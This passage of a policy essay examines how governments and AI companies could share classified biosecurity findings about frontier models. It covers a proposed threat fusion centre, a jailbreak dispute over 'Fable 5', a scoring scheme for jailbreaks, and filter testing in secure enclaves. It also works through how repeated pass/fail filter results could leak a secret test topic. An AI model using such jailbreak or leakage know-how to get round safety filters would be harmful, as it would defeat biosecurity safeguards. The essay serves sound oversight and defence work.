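Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center two weeks after the models returned. It would be a permanent body with secure computers and cleared staff from government and companies. Officials would share intelligence about who was seeking dangerous capabilities and how, and companies would use it to design tests and filters. In return, companies would report suspicious users to the government, after removing any information officials did not need. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would have priority. No law or order has created the centre.

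She argues that it is needed more in biology than in cyber. Cyber attacks are common, so companies know what one looks like and already have ways to warn each other. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what the government knows about them is highly classified. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can share unclassified warnings, but in her view existing bodies lack the legal authority, computers and highly cleared staff to handle classified ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security have also called for more sharing of this kind.

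The Fable 5 dispute supports only part of her case. The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave users anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Before anyone sent a letter, staff from both sides could have worked together to try the technique on several other models, perhaps in a day or two. A fusion centre would be a good place for this kind of testing.

The main obstacle in June, however, was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was or to decide what to do about it. Secrecy mattered less, because the evidence came from a company and Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the same report. Anthropic has since drafted a scoring system with other companies that rates a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easy it is to discover.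 The Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right.

A fusion centre would not have stopped the Commerce Department from acting alone either. To prevent that, Congress or the president would have to require the department to consult the centre before acting, except in an emergency.

The centre could be much more useful in a biological dispute. Suppose a model's output included the reason a certain approach fails, and an intelligence report showed that a foreign laboratory was stuck on that problem. Uncleared company staff would think the answer trivial, and officials could not tell them why it mattered. A cleared colleague at the centre could confirm that the concern was real. The centre could run the test in an enclave, or be the part of an enclave that deals with companies.

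Reports of suspicious users would contain private conversations, and an innocent vaccine researcher might end up in an intelligence file. Hersman wants strong protections for civil liberties, which should include a time limit on keeping the reports and a ban on using them for unrelated investigations.

### A dangerous result a week before release

Suppose examiners in an enclave are testing a company's new general-purpose model and find that it solves a secret biological problem that no earlier model could. The company plans to release the model a week later. The company has signed a voluntary testing agreement and employs three engineers with suitable clearances.

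The examiners should first repeat the test and confirm that they have the version the company means to release. They can then brief the three engineers, who need to know the result to respond to it. The engineers are not allowed to share it with uncleared colleagues, who may include the chief executive. An agency head can share secrets with uncleared people when lives are in immediate danger, but it is hard to argue that they are while the model is unreleased and the company can wait.

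Officials should therefore also write an unclassified message, such as "This version gives serious help with a biological task, and we advise you not to release it yet." The chief executive can act on that without learning what the task was. If trusted partners already have the model, the company can suspend their access for the same reason. Allied governments would need separate approval to receive the details. The public should probably hear nothing until the fault is fixed, because attackers would learn from an announcement which model to steal.

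The government can ask for a delay, and most companies would probably agree to one. If this company refused, neither the testing agreement nor the June order would let officials forbid the release. Officials could not classify the model either, because the government does not own or control it. The Commerce Department could send a letter like the one Anthropic received, but export controls are poorly suited to this danger. A company able to check users' nationality could obey the letter and still serve every American user, including one who wanted to start an outbreak. The company could also go to court, where the government would have to defend a contested reading of the law and might have to discuss the secret test.

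Anthropic argues that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. For biology, the law could let a named official delay a release for a short time, say 30 days, after making a written finding. The company could appeal to a judge with access to the secret evidence. Congress has not passed such a law.

A broad fix makes it easier for the company to correct the model without revealing the test. The company could send most biology questions to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Someone studying the new safeguard would learn only that the company was worried about biology in general. Students and doctors would get worse answers for a while, but the company might be able to release the model on time for other uses.

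A narrower fix would restore those answers, but the engineers would need more information. The examiners could describe an unclassified type of conversation to block, as the nuclear experts did for Anthropic, though that description came after a year of testing. The engineers could then train a filter on harmless examples and send it to the enclave, where the examiners would repeat the secret test and report only whether the filter passed.

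Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the secret problem. Suppose the problem could concern any of 1,000 equally likely topics. The company could block half of them, see whether the filter passed, and then divide the remaining topics in the same way. Three rounds would narrow the list to 125 topics, and ten would identify the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The examiners should allow only a few rounds and require each filter to cover a wide subject.

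The filter also needs support from other safeguards, because an attacker can keep trying. The company should watch for repeated attempts and close the attacker's account.

None of these fixes would work if the company planned to publish the weights, because users could run the model without the filter. The company would have to keep the weights private or retrain the model without the ability, which would take much longer than a week.

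### Favouritism and pressure

A secret review gives an advantage to companies that take part. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the cyber framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), and smaller and open-source developers fear that the rules will entrench the largest companies. The June order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. In biology, a drug company could file patents first if it got a powerful model months before its competitors. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish the criteria, the names of the partners and a way to apply.

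Companies could also use a secret channel to damage each other. Rivalry is an unlikely explanation for Amazon's report on Fable 5, since Amazon works with Anthropic on cyber defence, but a competitor could use the same route to raise doubts about a model just before its release. The accused company, or at least a cleared employee, should be able to see the evidence before officials act.

Developers are less free to refuse government requests when the government is also a customer. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security" after disputes over military use, surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026). Other companies could reasonably conclude that they might lose unrelated contracts if they refused one request. In July, Kessler told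 Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, another developer limited its new model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Governments can also come under pressure. If a government's biodefence laboratories relied on one company's model, officials would be reluctant to announce that the model was unsafe. The agency that tests models should therefore be separate from the one that buys them, and a laboratory should keep a second supplier's model ready.

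Small companies may have nobody who is allowed to hear a classified result. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, which is longer than the gap between many model releases. The government could clear two or three people at each developer in advance, but this would be hard for a company with mainly foreign staff and harder still for a university group that trains biological AI models. For those developers, CAISI or a fusion centre could act as a go-between, reading the classified result and writing unclassified advice. The developers would have to take that advice partly on trust, so the go-between should also tell them how confident the examiners are and what change the examiners would accept.

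### Open-weight and foreign models

All these arrangements assume that a company controls its model and will talk to the government. Neither is true of an open-weight model from a foreign developer. Examiners can test such a model without anyone's permission, but nobody can recall it if they find something dangerous. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped US export restrictions for that reason.

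Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models in general ability. If the same lag applied in biology, a dangerous ability found in a company's model today would be freely available in about four months, without working safeguards. A 30-day review would take a quarter of that time. In that case, officials should treat the secret finding as an early warning. They could use the four months to improve DNA screening, check stocks of countermeasures and ask the large cloud companies to filter the open models they host.

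The lag in biology could differ from the general lag. It might be longer if open developers left hazardous data out of training, or if the ability depended on unpublished measurements. It might be shorter if someone fine-tuned an open model specifically for biology. An enclave could help measure the lag by giving each new open-weight model the same secret tests as the companies' models and recording how many months open-weight models took to match the companies' scores.

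The government kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for 18 days, but Anthropic's comparison showed that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software faults. Acting against one company therefore has limits. A control on an American model is justified only if the model can do something that others can't, so examiners should test other models before recommending a control.

Foreign governments have their own reason to worry about American controls. The 12 June letter cut off every foreign user within hours, and when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on credits from two American companies, so a similar letter could stop its work during an outbreak. The lab could protect itself by keeping an open-weight model, even a less capable one, on its own computers, and by asking Washington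 to agree in advance to let public health partners keep their access.
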